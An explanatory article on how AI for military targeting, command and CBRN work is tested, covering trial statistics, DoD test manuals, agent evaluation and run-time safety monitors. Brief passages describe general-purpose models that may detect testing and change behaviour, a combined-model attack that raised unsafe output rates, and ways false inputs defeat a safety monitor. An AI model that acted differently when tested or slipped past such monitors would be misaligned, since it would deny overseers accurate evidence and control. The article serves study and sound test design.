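# Validating AI for military and CBRN use: safety testing, unintended consequences and who does the testing

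## What is being validated, and against what harms?

Validating AI for military and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) use means finding out whether an AI system is safe enough for weapons, targeting, command, or tasks that involve CBRN hazards. Defence ministries, weapons laboratories, AI companies and government testing centres each do part of this work. The field also includes testing whether general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, could help someone make a CBRN weapon.

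Project Maven gives an idea of the scale. The US Defense Department started it in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, and Palantir took it over after Google withdrew in 2018. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven now draws on more than 150 data sources, marks possible targets and proposes a weapon for each. In March 2026, three weeks into a campaign of thousands of strikes on Iran, a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), described Maven as the US military's primary AI operating system. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, a Pentagon official told the conference covered by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

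### The vocabulary, with one example

Picture something much simpler than Maven: software that draws a box around every vehicle in drone video and labels it tank, truck or car. The army that ordered it wrote a specification, which demands that the tool find 90 of every 100 tanks in clear daylight video. (The figure is invented.)

Verification checks the tool against that specification. Engineers run it on daylight clips whose contents they already know, count the tanks it finds and compare the count with 90. Validation checks that the tool does what its users need in the conditions they will face. A tool that meets the whole specification can still be useless if the unit flies mostly at dusk, over villages, against an enemy that covers its tanks with nets.

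The Defense Department's formal definitions, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), come from the field of simulation and are narrower, but they draw the same contrast. Under them, verification means that a model matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation concerns how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use.

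Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense. They set aside part of their data as a "validation set" and use it to tune the model during training. A "validation accuracy of 95 per cent" is therefore the developer's own measurement, made on data much like the training data, and it has little bearing on whether the tool suits a unit that flies at dusk.

The developer or the programme office usually runs developmental testing during design, to find and fix faults. For example, they might vary the drone's altitude, see where the boxes go wrong, retrain the tool and test it again. In operational testing, typical soldiers use the tool in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is fit to field. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the department's rulebook for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has testers judge effectiveness, suitability, survivability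 and, where it applies, lethality. For the vehicle tool, this would roughly mean checking whether the unit finds more tanks with it than without it, whether ordinary soldiers can keep it running, and whether it still works when an enemy tries to fool it. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) presents developmental testing as preparation for operational testing.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that together justify confidence in a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Defense Department and two research organisations that work for it, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". Under this definition, the confidence applies only while the system operates within its defined scope, and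 it must last through the system's whole life. The definition refers to "unacceptable" risks because nobody can show that a system is free of risk.

For the vehicle tool, assurance would draw on test scores, records of where the training video came from, cybersecurity reports and legal reviews. A safety case is a structured argument that such evidence shows the tool is acceptably safe for a stated use. (The "assurance case" of Kapusta and colleagues is broader, since it must also show that the system works.) An argument is necessary because a single score is so little evidence by itself. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in an outline for a testing standard that AI evaluations will often reveal tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures.

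### From data to a fielded system

A model is only one part of a system. It reaches soldiers through several stages, and tests at one stage do not cover the next.

To build a vision model that recognizes vehicles, developers collect drone video and people mark the vehicles in it. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may run to hundreds of millions, until its labels match the human ones. If all the video comes from one desert range, the model may do badly in a forest, and test clips from the same range won't reveal the problem. The Defense Department warns in its guidebook that a system trained on unrepresentative data can look effective when the test data are unrealistic too.

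A good score on fresh, realistic clips shows only that the model performs well by itself. Engineers may then compress it to fit the drone's processor. They also connect it to the camera and send its labels to a map display and perhaps to other AI tools. Parts that worked alone can behave unexpectedly once they are joined, which the department calls "intra-system emergence". It advises engineers to join and test the parts a few at a time.

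Validation also covers the people who use the tool. A corporal on a third night shift may not know, as the engineer who built it does, that the tool confuses tanks with tractors under trees. The guidebook therefore advises judging the quality of training on representative troops and leaving out engineers, contractors and "golden" crews. Workload matters too. Tom's Hardware cites an official's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that about 20 people using it matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If both figures described the same shift, which is far from certain, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. A commander would learn very little about that shift from a test in which analysts take ten minutes over each recommendation.

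An AI system's performance can also change after fielding. Seasons change, and the enemy repaints its vehicles. Even a dirty camera lens, the guidebook's example, can be enough to make an AI component less effective. The gradual divergence between tested and actual performance is called "performance drift", and software updates can also cause it. If developers retrain the model to correct the drift, testers have to test the changed model again. On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Defense Department concludes that assessment must continue after fielding, and Kapusta and colleagues make any declaration of assurance conditional on continued work to maintain it. Any claim that a system passed its tests therefore needs to include the version tested and the date.

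### Four kinds of system

AI for targeting and in weapons ranges from aids that point out a possible target to autonomous weapon systems, which the Defense Department defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department's Directive 3000.09 governs these systems and, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), also covers semi-autonomous weapons that contain AI. The vehicle tool falls into this category once its boxes are used for a strike. So does much of Maven, although Palantir says, in a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

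AI that advises commanders produces summaries, rankings and recommended courses of action. This use is hard to separate from targeting, and Maven shows both on one screen. Its yellow box is a targeting aid, while its proposal to assign a particular aircraft and munition to that box is advice to a commander.

AI is also used in defence against CBRN hazards, in nuclear weapons laboratories and in nuclear facilities. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, a page on its national-security work, the agency that maintains US warheads uses fast AI "surrogates" in place of slow physics simulations, including digital twins that predict how existing weapons will age. Other tools search large quantities of data for signs of illicit nuclear activity abroad. The agency is also exploring AI for the design and manufacture of weapons. If a surrogate wrongly predicts that an ageing component is sound,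 the faulty component may stay in the stockpile for years before anyone notices.

The remaining kind is general-purpose models, which are relevant because an outsider might use one to seek a CBRN weapon. In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), renamed from CAISI in 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes it as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. Its work includes studying whether hostile actors could misuse models to help develop chemical or biological weapons, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, a profile of its acting director.

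These kinds describe roles, and one model can have more than one. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The same family of models that testers probe for what a stranger could do with it was thus also part of a military command system. The Defense Department's operational-testing manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI, the category that includes Claude, until test procedures mature. The manual therefore gave testers no procedure for evaluating Claude in this role, though Claude may still have been tested for it.

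### Two meanings of "safe"

Testers consider a weapon, a command aid or a radiation detector safe if it does its job without causing harm that its owners would find unacceptable. In CBRN tests, they consider a general-purpose model safe if it would give an outsider little help towards a weapon. They usually measure that help as uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with other available resources.

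Because of this difference, better performance does not always make a system safer. Improving the vehicle tool normally does, since it labels fewer trucks as tanks. But if a chatbot gets better at answering expert questions about dangerous pathogens, its developer has more to worry about, and the model's safety then depends on whether safeguards keep those answers from people who would misuse them.

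Operational testers want the vehicle tool as soldiers will have it, with every safety feature in place. CAISI's evaluators, by contrast, frequently receive models whose safeguards the developers have reduced or removed, so that they can measure the models' underlying capabilities, according to NIST's May 2026 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Finding a dangerous capability in such a test does not prove that the public version is dangerous, because its safeguards may block that capability. Those same safeguards can hide the capability from anyone who tests only the public version.

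People easily confuse the two meanings. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues that "Good AI is safe AI": high performance and safety go together, so testers should accredit each model for a specific use rather than give blanket approval. This is mostly sensible advice for targeting tools, but it fails as a general rule because a model that is very good at chemistry could be a larger CBRN risk for that reason. The Department of Energy has to consider both meanings, since it wants capable AI for its own weapons laboratories and also leads the US government's tests of commercial models for nuclear and radiological risk.

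### Unintended consequences

Harm is hard to define for weapons because they are designed to cause it. Kapusta and colleagues define it as "undesirable impact" on individuals, property, the environment, society or the mission, so somebody has to decide whose wishes determine what is undesirable. In their terms, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a mishap is an event that results in harm, and risk combines a mishap's severity and probability. The Defense Department's manual illustrates system safety with the example of reducing "accidents, mistakes, or misuse" that could cause unnecessary harm to users, equipment or other systems. The example doesn't mention civilians. It is only an illustration, and the manual also refers testers to the department's ethical principles, but a tester who relied on it alone would leave out the people most exposed to a targeting error.

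The manual lists the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" among the properties of an acceptable system, but its glossary does not define the phrase. A workable definition is a harmful effect that the system's designers and commanders did not seek, whether or not a component failed. The definition does not require a component failure because four of the five forms below can occur while every component works.

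Malfunction is the familiar cause of harm. For example, mud covers a drone's lens, the AI tool analyzing its video misses a tank, and a patrol drives into it. Developmental testing exists largely to find such faults.

A system can also cause harm by working as designed in the wrong setting. The Cipher Brief gives the example of the torpedo in the film *The Hunt for Red October*. Its crew has switched off the safety features, and it homes in on the nearest large source of sound, as programmed, which is the submarine that fired it. The vehicle tool can cause harm in a similar but less obvious way. If only fighters drive a certain pickup in one region, analysts there learn to treat the label "pickup" as a warning. If the unit then moves to a region where farmers drive the same truck, the labels are still correct and the accuracy score is unchanged, but treating the label as a sign of a threat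 can now get farmers killed.

Misuse by the operator means use outside the approved purpose, and it need not be malicious. Commanders approved the boxes as a prompt for an analyst to look closer. On a busy night a tired shift starts passing them on as confirmed targets. (An outsider who turns a chatbot towards weapons is a separate problem, and belongs to the other meaning of "safe".)

Some harms arise only when systems interact. The vehicle tool sends its best guesses to a second program, which treats them all as facts when it recommends strikes. Separate test teams can miss such combinations. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both teams approve the robot, but neither has checked whether doctored sensor input could cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

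The last form is escalation between states. In an invented example, the tool labels a convoy near a border as missile launchers, and a commander raises the alert level. The neighbouring state takes the alert for preparation to attack and moves its real launchers out of their shelters, where the tool finds them and labels them correctly. These correct labels then seem to confirm the original mistake. The Cipher Brief also uses a fictional example, the 1983 film *War Games*, in which a military computer that cannot tell a game from reality nearly starts a world war. No trial of the drone tool on a test range could reveal such a spiral, because there is no neighbouring state there to react.

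## Why is a machine-learning system harder to test than other weapons technology?

Testers of shells, fuses and missiles fire a sample and infer how the rest will perform. The statistics of sampling are as strict for these weapons as for AI, but with older technology engineers can usually supplement the sample with physical theory. If a gun's shells land where ballistics predicts at 10 and at 20 kilometres, testers don't need to fire at every distance in between. The Defense Department's web page on testing AI-enabled systems explains that machine learning lacks such an underlying theory, which makes it difficult to interpolate between test points or extrapolate beyond them. Testers therefore have to rely much more on trials.

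### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an army wants to show that the vehicle tool misses fewer than 1 tank in 1,000, and the tool misses none during testing. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the tool would find the tank in any one trial with probability 0.999, and in all of n independent trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that last probability must be no more than 5 per cent. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, gives the same figure for the same target. Testers can estimate the number of trials with the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the failure rate they want to rule out.

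Looser claims need far fewer trials. Showing a failure rate below 5 per cent takes 59 clean trials, or about 45 if 90 per cent confidence is enough, as *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on learned control policies, calculates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that ruling out one failure in a billion takes roughly three billion clean runs. Any failure increases the number of trials needed. A test plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 trials to support the 1-in-1,000 claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) models how an assessor's confidence in self-driving software changes with the evidence, and under one set of starting beliefs no finite number of clean results makes up for a single failure.

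The same test, passed without a failure, can therefore be strong evidence about common faults and almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for 520 trials without a failure. That result is about 14 times as probable for a system that fails 1 time in 200 as for one that fails 1 time in 100. It is only 1.3 times as probable for a system that fails 1 time in 2,000 as for one that fails 1 time in 1,000.

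So far the army has made one claim about one mix of conditions. Suppose six conditions vary (say time of day, weather, terrain, altitude, camouflage and vehicle type), with four levels each, giving 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent in each combination, the army needs 59 trials without a failure in each, or 241,664 in total. The 412th Test Wing of the US Air Force flies just over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies, so at one trial per mission it would need about 127 years. This is only a rough scale, because one mission could hold several trials. Even then, if the tool really failed 5 per cent of the time everywhere, about 200 of the 4,096 combinations would pass by luck.

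The army could settle for measuring the tool's overall failure rate. 59 trials without a failure, drawn at random from all the combinations in the proportions expected in use, would be enough to show that this rate is below 5 per cent. But suppose the tool always misses netted tanks in wet forest at dusk when the drone flies high, and that this is one of 4,096 equally common combinations. That failure adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, and 59 random trials would almost certainly not include that combination.

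### What counts as one trial

All these numbers assume that trials are independent, meaning that each is drawn afresh from the conditions of use and success in one does not make success in another more likely. Video frames easily violate this assumption. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 frames last about 100 seconds, and a tool that finds a tank in one frame will almost certainly find it in the next. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection with laser scanners, therefore allows a whole recorded sequence, instead of a frame, to count as the independent unit.

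Statisticians have a rough correction for results that are partly correlated. They divide the total number of clips by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips from each flight and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. With 100 clips from each of 30 flights and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 clips provide about as much information as 144 independent ones. A test with no failures would then support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent, not the 0.1 per cent the army thought it had shown.

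Copies of one model cause a worse version of the same problem. Suppose the army buys 50 drones, loads the same trained model on each and flies them all past the same 60 parked tanks. If the drones' cameras see much the same picture, the army has effectively run 60 trials rather than 3,000, because the copies share every learned weakness and will succeed or fail together. The shared weakness matters more in battle, where a camouflage net that hides a tank from one copy probably hides it from the whole swarm. Fifty human spotters tend to make different mistakes, so one may notice a tank that another missed.

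Kaur raises a further complication with advanced general-purpose models, which might detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour throughout the test. Extra trials would then help little, because the same change would affect every answer.

### Learned behaviour, new conditions and an enemy who adapts

An engineer can specify a fuse completely, for example by requiring it to detonate 10 metres above the ground, give or take one metre, but nobody can specify "tank" as completely. The definition would have to settle whether to count a burnt-out hull, an inflatable decoy or a captured tank with a friendly crew. Developers instead train the system on labelled pictures. Where the pictures leave such a question open, training settles it in a way that nobody chose, and testers have no agreed answer to check the result against. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation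 of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

Inspecting the model can't make up for gaps in testing, because its parameters generally have no plain interpretation. The Defense Department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists five reasons why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components: this opacity, unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, the huge number of parameters and the complicated influence of the training data.

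Distribution shift is a difference between the data that a model learned from, or that testers used, and what it meets in the field. The mildest form changes only the mix. Imagine that the vehicle tool finds 95 per cent of tanks in the open and 60 per cent under trees. In a test set with nine open scenes for every wooded one, it scores 91.5 per cent. If four-fifths of the enemy's tanks are under trees, the same tool finds 67 per cent of them. Testers can correct for this, provided that they recorded results for each kind of terrain and can guess the new mix. (A change in how rare the targets are also alters how many alarms are false, a problem familiar from CBRN detectors.)

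Testers can't correct for something absent from every test. If crews weld metal cages over their turrets after the trials, the testers have no trials of caged tanks, so the formula that bounds the failure rate after failure-free trials gives no bound. A gunner might recognize the tank under the cage, and the tool might too, but its score from the earlier trials isn't evidence that it will.

Enemies adapt to every weapon, and radar crews have long dealt with decoys, but very small changes may be enough to fool a machine-learning system. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, even undetectable changes in the input sometimes alter the output. The trial arithmetic also depends on conditions coming up at random, but an enemy chooses them. Suppose the tool misses 1 tank in 1,000 in a fair sample, always because of one unusual pattern of netting. An enemy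 who discovers the pattern can put it on 200 tanks, and the miss rate for those tanks will be close to 100 per cent, even though the original figure was correct.

Retraining the tool on pictures of the new netting can change any of the model's parameters, so the new version may spot the nets but start missing tanks that are crossing water. Engineers who replace a missile's battery can usually keep their wind-tunnel results, because they know which parts the battery affects. They have no comparable way to tell which old results still hold for a retrained network. The 2,995 clean trials were run on a version that is no longer in service, and the Defense Department considers rapid configuration changes a further obstacle to generalizing from particular tests. Under a rule that gave a programme 30 days to deploy each new model, testers would have to run about 100 trials a day to repeat them all.

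### Agents in command and control

The vehicle tool gives one output for one input. An agentic system, or agent, works towards a goal over many steps. It chooses which sources to consult, runs other software, keeps a memory and may hand parts of the task to subagents. In June 2026 the Defense Department launched Agent Network and promised to test it rigorously. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders. Two months later, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined how much confidence current test methods can justify in such a system.

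The researchers screened 26 documents, chiefly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document described it in enough detail to show what testers examine, at which stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that the description stated or directly implied, which left eight. They compared these with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and delegation, and held about a dozen interviews with specialists in testing, acquisition, frontier AI and military policy. They concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

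| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | It devises actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiable inputs | They know what data the system will receive | It picks its own sources while running |
| Fixed integration surface | The connected tools and platforms stay as tested | Tools and subagents can join after certification |
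| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so identical starts diverge |
| Current evidence | Results hold until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour under the same software version |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same from test design to use | It reorders its own priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Subagents exchange free text that no specification covers |
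| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Opacity, adaptation and speed reduce both |

The paper illustrates the first row with an agent that allocates forces. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both as unit reassignments and might test only the harmless one.

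An agent's memory can also make test evidence out of date, and version control can't detect this. In another scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's tactical picture from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with real observations without marking which are which, so the relieving officer may mistake a guess for a sighting. The agent no longer behaves as it did in testing, but no rule requires a new test because the software hasn't changed.

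Small error rates also add up over long chains of steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the plan, about 18 per cent of its plans fail. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which Richard and colleagues doubt. They also worry that a fleet of agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together, as the 50 drones did.

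Some risks appear only when a system's parts are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment was a deliberate attack, not a test of a command system, but it shows that a combination of models can be unsafe even if each model passes its own test. Testing the whole system is also difficult because results can vary between runs by more than the reported effects, as they did in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents.

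Richard and colleagues think the weakened part of a safety case is the argument connecting test results to the safety claim. An army can still state a claim and collect test results, but it has much less reason to think that the fielded agent will behave like the tested one. They believe an army could again support narrower claims once the methods mature, such as that an agent stays within a stated mission or that software blocks certain actions before they happen. They found no support in the public record for broad claims about a whole system.

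The paper contains no experiments. One team drew its eight assumptions from documents and mostly inferred their conflict with AI agents from definitions, since most of the literature predates the deployment of agents. The paper also uses "weaken" broadly. Repeatability is weakened both when a planning agent's runs differ slightly and when they contradict each other, but only the contradictions would alarm a commander. Classified programmes and unwritten range practice may already have closed some of the gaps, and the researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They acknowledge most of these limitations. The paper is persuasive about which inferences need checking, but it doesn't show how often they fail. To begin to find out, somebody would have to run a real planning agent a few hundred times on the same problem.

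### Can testers get by with fewer trials?

Testers can reply that nobody would plan a test around the figure of 241,664. They would use a designed experiment, restrict the conditions of use and run most of the trials in simulation. Each of these methods reduces the testing burden, but the savings depend on assumptions.

A designed experiment tests a small set of combinations chosen to cover many interactions. For six conditions with four levels each, a suitable design needs 64 combinations to cover every combination of levels among any three conditions. At 59 failure-free trials per combination, that makes 3,776 trials, one sixty-fourth of the number needed to test every combination. The design assumes that no serious failure requires four or more conditions at once. Experience may justify this assumption for mechanical and conventional software faults, but Richard and colleagues point out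 that nobody has validated it for agents. The design could overlook the fault in the tool that misses netted tanks in wet forest at dusk from high up, because that fault depends on all six conditions.

Restricting the operating conditions reduces what testers have to prove. If the army approves the vehicle tool only for daylight and clear weather, two of the six conditions are fixed, and the remaining 256 combinations need 15,104 trials, one-sixteenth of the original number. But the army then can't use the tool at night, and it needs a reliable way to detect dusk. An enemy who learns of the limit will move after dark. Self-driving cars are similarly restricted by weather, type of road and speed, but Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can define the limits of a contested command problem so clearly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds a probability model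 of the conditions within the limits, from which testers can calculate how many random cases they need and when to stop. Labelled test data are still slow to gather, so the paper recommends adding simulated cases.

Simulation can't replace live trials, although a computer can run a million cases while a drone crew waits for the weather. Simulated runs measure failures in the simulator. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the rate at which simulator and reality disagree, and only live trials reveal that disagreement. If a tool passes a million simulated runs and 59 live flights all match the simulator's predictions, the army can claim a failure rate below about 5 per cent, which the 59 flights would have shown without a simulator. DOT&E, the Defense Department's operational test office, accordingly wants live data to validate and update digital models. Simulation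 is much better at finding failures than at proving their absence. If the tool fails a thousand runs in simulated fog, for example, testers know to fly the drone in fog next.

Mathematical proof can also replace some trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that the number of trials needed is proportional to the share of cases left unproven. If engineers could prove that the vehicle tool never fails in 90 per cent of cases, 299 trials without a failure from the other 10 per cent would support the 1-in-1,000 claim. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and there is none for "recognizes tanks". Proof is more promising for a rule such as "never release a weapon outside this zone", which software can check before each release.

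Testers can also choose harder trials. Kaur gives an illustrative calculation for attackers who succeed 90 per cent of the time against a bad system and 10 per cent of the time against a good one. A single failed attack by them gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean trials from a routine benchmark for 1-in-1,000 faults. An army might therefore learn more from a week of attacks by skilled soldiers with nets and decoys than from months of random flights. It would first have to measure the soldiers' success rates on systems already known to be good or bad. It would also have to bring them back for each new version of the tool, and whenever the enemy thought of a trick the soldiers hadn't tried.

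## How is a military AI system tested before it is used?

The US Defense Department publishes much of its test procedure, so an outsider can follow how a system is tested from the first data set to the field. The operational-testing manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, binds the whole department. The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems and the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems are advisory, and the latter describes itself as "not a directive". The department has been rewriting its rules for buying and fielding technology during 2026, so a programme starting now would have to check for newer versions of all three documents.

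The Defense Department's manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle tool did. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which series of actions achieves a goal. Leaving out reinforcement learning is a large omission because developers commonly use it to teach drones and other robots how to move. A controller trained this way still has to meet the department's general test rules, but the manual has no procedure for testing it.

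### Data and model tests

Testing starts before the system is complete. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, needs a data plan that records where the data came from and what they are unsuitable for. The manual divides the data into four sets.

| Data set | Purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Developers, who must give testers access |
| Validation | Tunes the model during training | Developers, who must give testers access |
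| Test | Measures the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures how the model copes with new conditions | Testers only |

The independent set must not share any examples with the other three. It has to resemble planned operations, allow for faulty inputs and include kinds of scene that are new to the model. For the vehicle tool, it might contain clips from a forest range that the developer has never visited, some shot through a dirty lens. The operational testers withhold these clips from the developer, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints.

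Testers withhold the clips because developers train many versions of a model and keep the best. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each of which really finds 90 per cent of tanks, and score each on 400 clips. Chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.5 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015). If the versions' errors were unrelated, the highest score of the 20 would on average be nearly 93 per cent, and the developers would in good faith report 93 per cent for a tool that finds 90. Fresh clips would correct the estimate, but they also become less reliable with reuse, because each time testers report a score and developers retrain in response, a little information about the withheld clips leaks into the next version. Under the manual, the independent set grows over time to cover more conditions, and the new clips also offset some of this leakage.

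Test plans have to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, and it can mislead badly when targets are rare. If a tool checks 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them tanks, and finds 90 of the tanks but wrongly labels 99 other vehicles as tanks, its accuracy is 98.9 per cent. A useless tool that never reported a tank would score slightly higher, at 99 per cent. The first tool's recall, the share of real tanks it finds, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "tank" labels that are right, is only 48 per cent, which matters to an analyst who has to act on those labels.

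Training also involves chance, so the same data can produce a different model on each run. A test score therefore applies only to the model that was tested, and a developer who retrains on the same data needs to test the new model.

The trained model then moves to the next stage with a "model card", which records its results and limits, and a "data card", which describes the data behind it. Testers also need the training data and methods in enough detail to check the developer's figures. Companies may regard these as trade secrets, so under the manual, testers work with the programme manager on the contract's access terms.

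### Integration

Once engineers have built the model into the drone, a joint test team, which must include AI specialists, sets the requirements for the next tests. These tests check whether the model performs as well on the drone as in the laboratory, and what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong.

One technique in the manual, differential testing, compares similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Engineers could run the original vehicle model and the compressed version for the drone on a million frames, then look only at the frames where the two disagree, without having to label all the frames first. But the comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, and a compressed copy will inherit most of the original's errors. Another technique, fuzz testing, feeds a program random or unexpected inputs. It is good at provoking crashes but less useful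 for finding images the model would misclassify, such as a tractor that looks like a tank.

Testers do much of this work in "live, virtual, constructive" environments, which mix real equipment, people in simulators and wholly simulated forces. A real drone might fly over an empty range while its software receives pictures of a simulated tank column. Testers can simulate failures that are too dangerous to stage for real, such as losing the control link above a village. According to the manual, testers who validate such an environment should concentrate on how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings.

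AI may also have written some of the software that joins the parts. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The same review applies to automated tests that an AI wrote. This is sensible because a faulty test can let a faulty program pass, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as they can.

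Operational testers receive the results, a record of the configuration and a list of any unexpected behaviour, and use these to decide what to try in their own trials.

### Run-time assurance

Some engineers use run-time assurance so that they don't have to trust the machine-learning part of a system completely. A simple program monitors the complicated one while it operates and takes over if the complicated one is about to break a rule. Engineers can verify the simple program thoroughly because it contains no machine learning. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems includes an architecture for run-time assurance, and the guidebook on autonomous systems lists it as a recommended method.

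If a drone with a learned controller must never cross a certain line on the map, its designers can add a backup controller that can only brake and hover, and a monitor that repeatedly calculates whether the drone could still stop in time. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the drone needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 40 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 20 + 160 = 180 metres. The learned controller operates without restriction while the drone is further than that from the line. At 180 metres, the monitor hands control to the backup.

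Testers can prove things about the monitor and the backup that they could never prove about the learned controller. The proof still holds after developers retrain the controller, provided the drone's brakes and sensors haven't changed.

But a proof about the monitor depends on assumptions about the physical world. If a strong tailwind cuts the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 220 metres to stop and overshoots the line by 40 metres. If an enemy feeds it a false position, the monitor will enforce the wrong line. The monitor can also enforce only rules about things it can measure, so it couldn't detect that the vehicle tool had labelled a tractor as a tank.

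Run-time assurance also makes test results harder to interpret. A hundred flights without a crossing are good evidence about the whole drone, but they provide little evidence about the learned controller if the monitor had to take over on 30 of them. A useful test report therefore gives the number of takeovers as well as the number of violations.

### Tests with the crew

Once a crew is using the system, testers following the manual measure how often it does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended, and how quickly it responds. They also examine whether operators can predict what it will do, including as it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice odd behaviour early enough to step in. The methods include cognitive and physiological measurements of the operators.

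The manual asks about the "existence of confidence" between user and system, which is a poor target if testers take it literally. Suppose the vehicle tool gives a crew 100 alerts, 20 of them false. A crew that accepts all 100 has plenty of confidence and passes on 20 mistakes. Testers would learn more by checking whether the crew's confidence is higher for the 80 correct alerts than for the 20 false ones. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems has a better term for what they want, "calibrated trust". (How often real crews manage it is a large subject of its own.)

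The findings from these tests can lead to changes in the software, but also to a redesigned screen, a longer training course or a limit on how many alerts one analyst handles in an hour. Later trials need to use the same limit, or they will be testing a different combination of people and machine.

### Operational trials

An operational test agency, a military organization that runs tests with typical users, is responsible for each operational trial. Its testers first assess the risks based on the mission, and this assessment determines how much testing the system gets. They then write a plan that prioritizes conditions likely to push the system outside its limits, hold a readiness review and run the trial. For programmes on its oversight list, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reviews and approves the plan. It can also approve exceptions to the manual.

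The manual requires testers to define the range of conditions in which soldiers will use the system and to develop a "rationale" for its performance across all of them. This requirement is realistic because nobody could fly 59 trials in each of the vehicle tool's 4,096 combinations of conditions, but testers can explain why results from 64 combinations should carry over to the rest. The quality of a trial depends heavily on that explanation, and the manual sets no numerical standard for it.

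Testers may also reuse earlier evidence, including the contractor's own tests and simulation results. This avoids many test flights. Under the manual, testers record how inputs and outputs changed between versions, so that old results stay matched to the right version.

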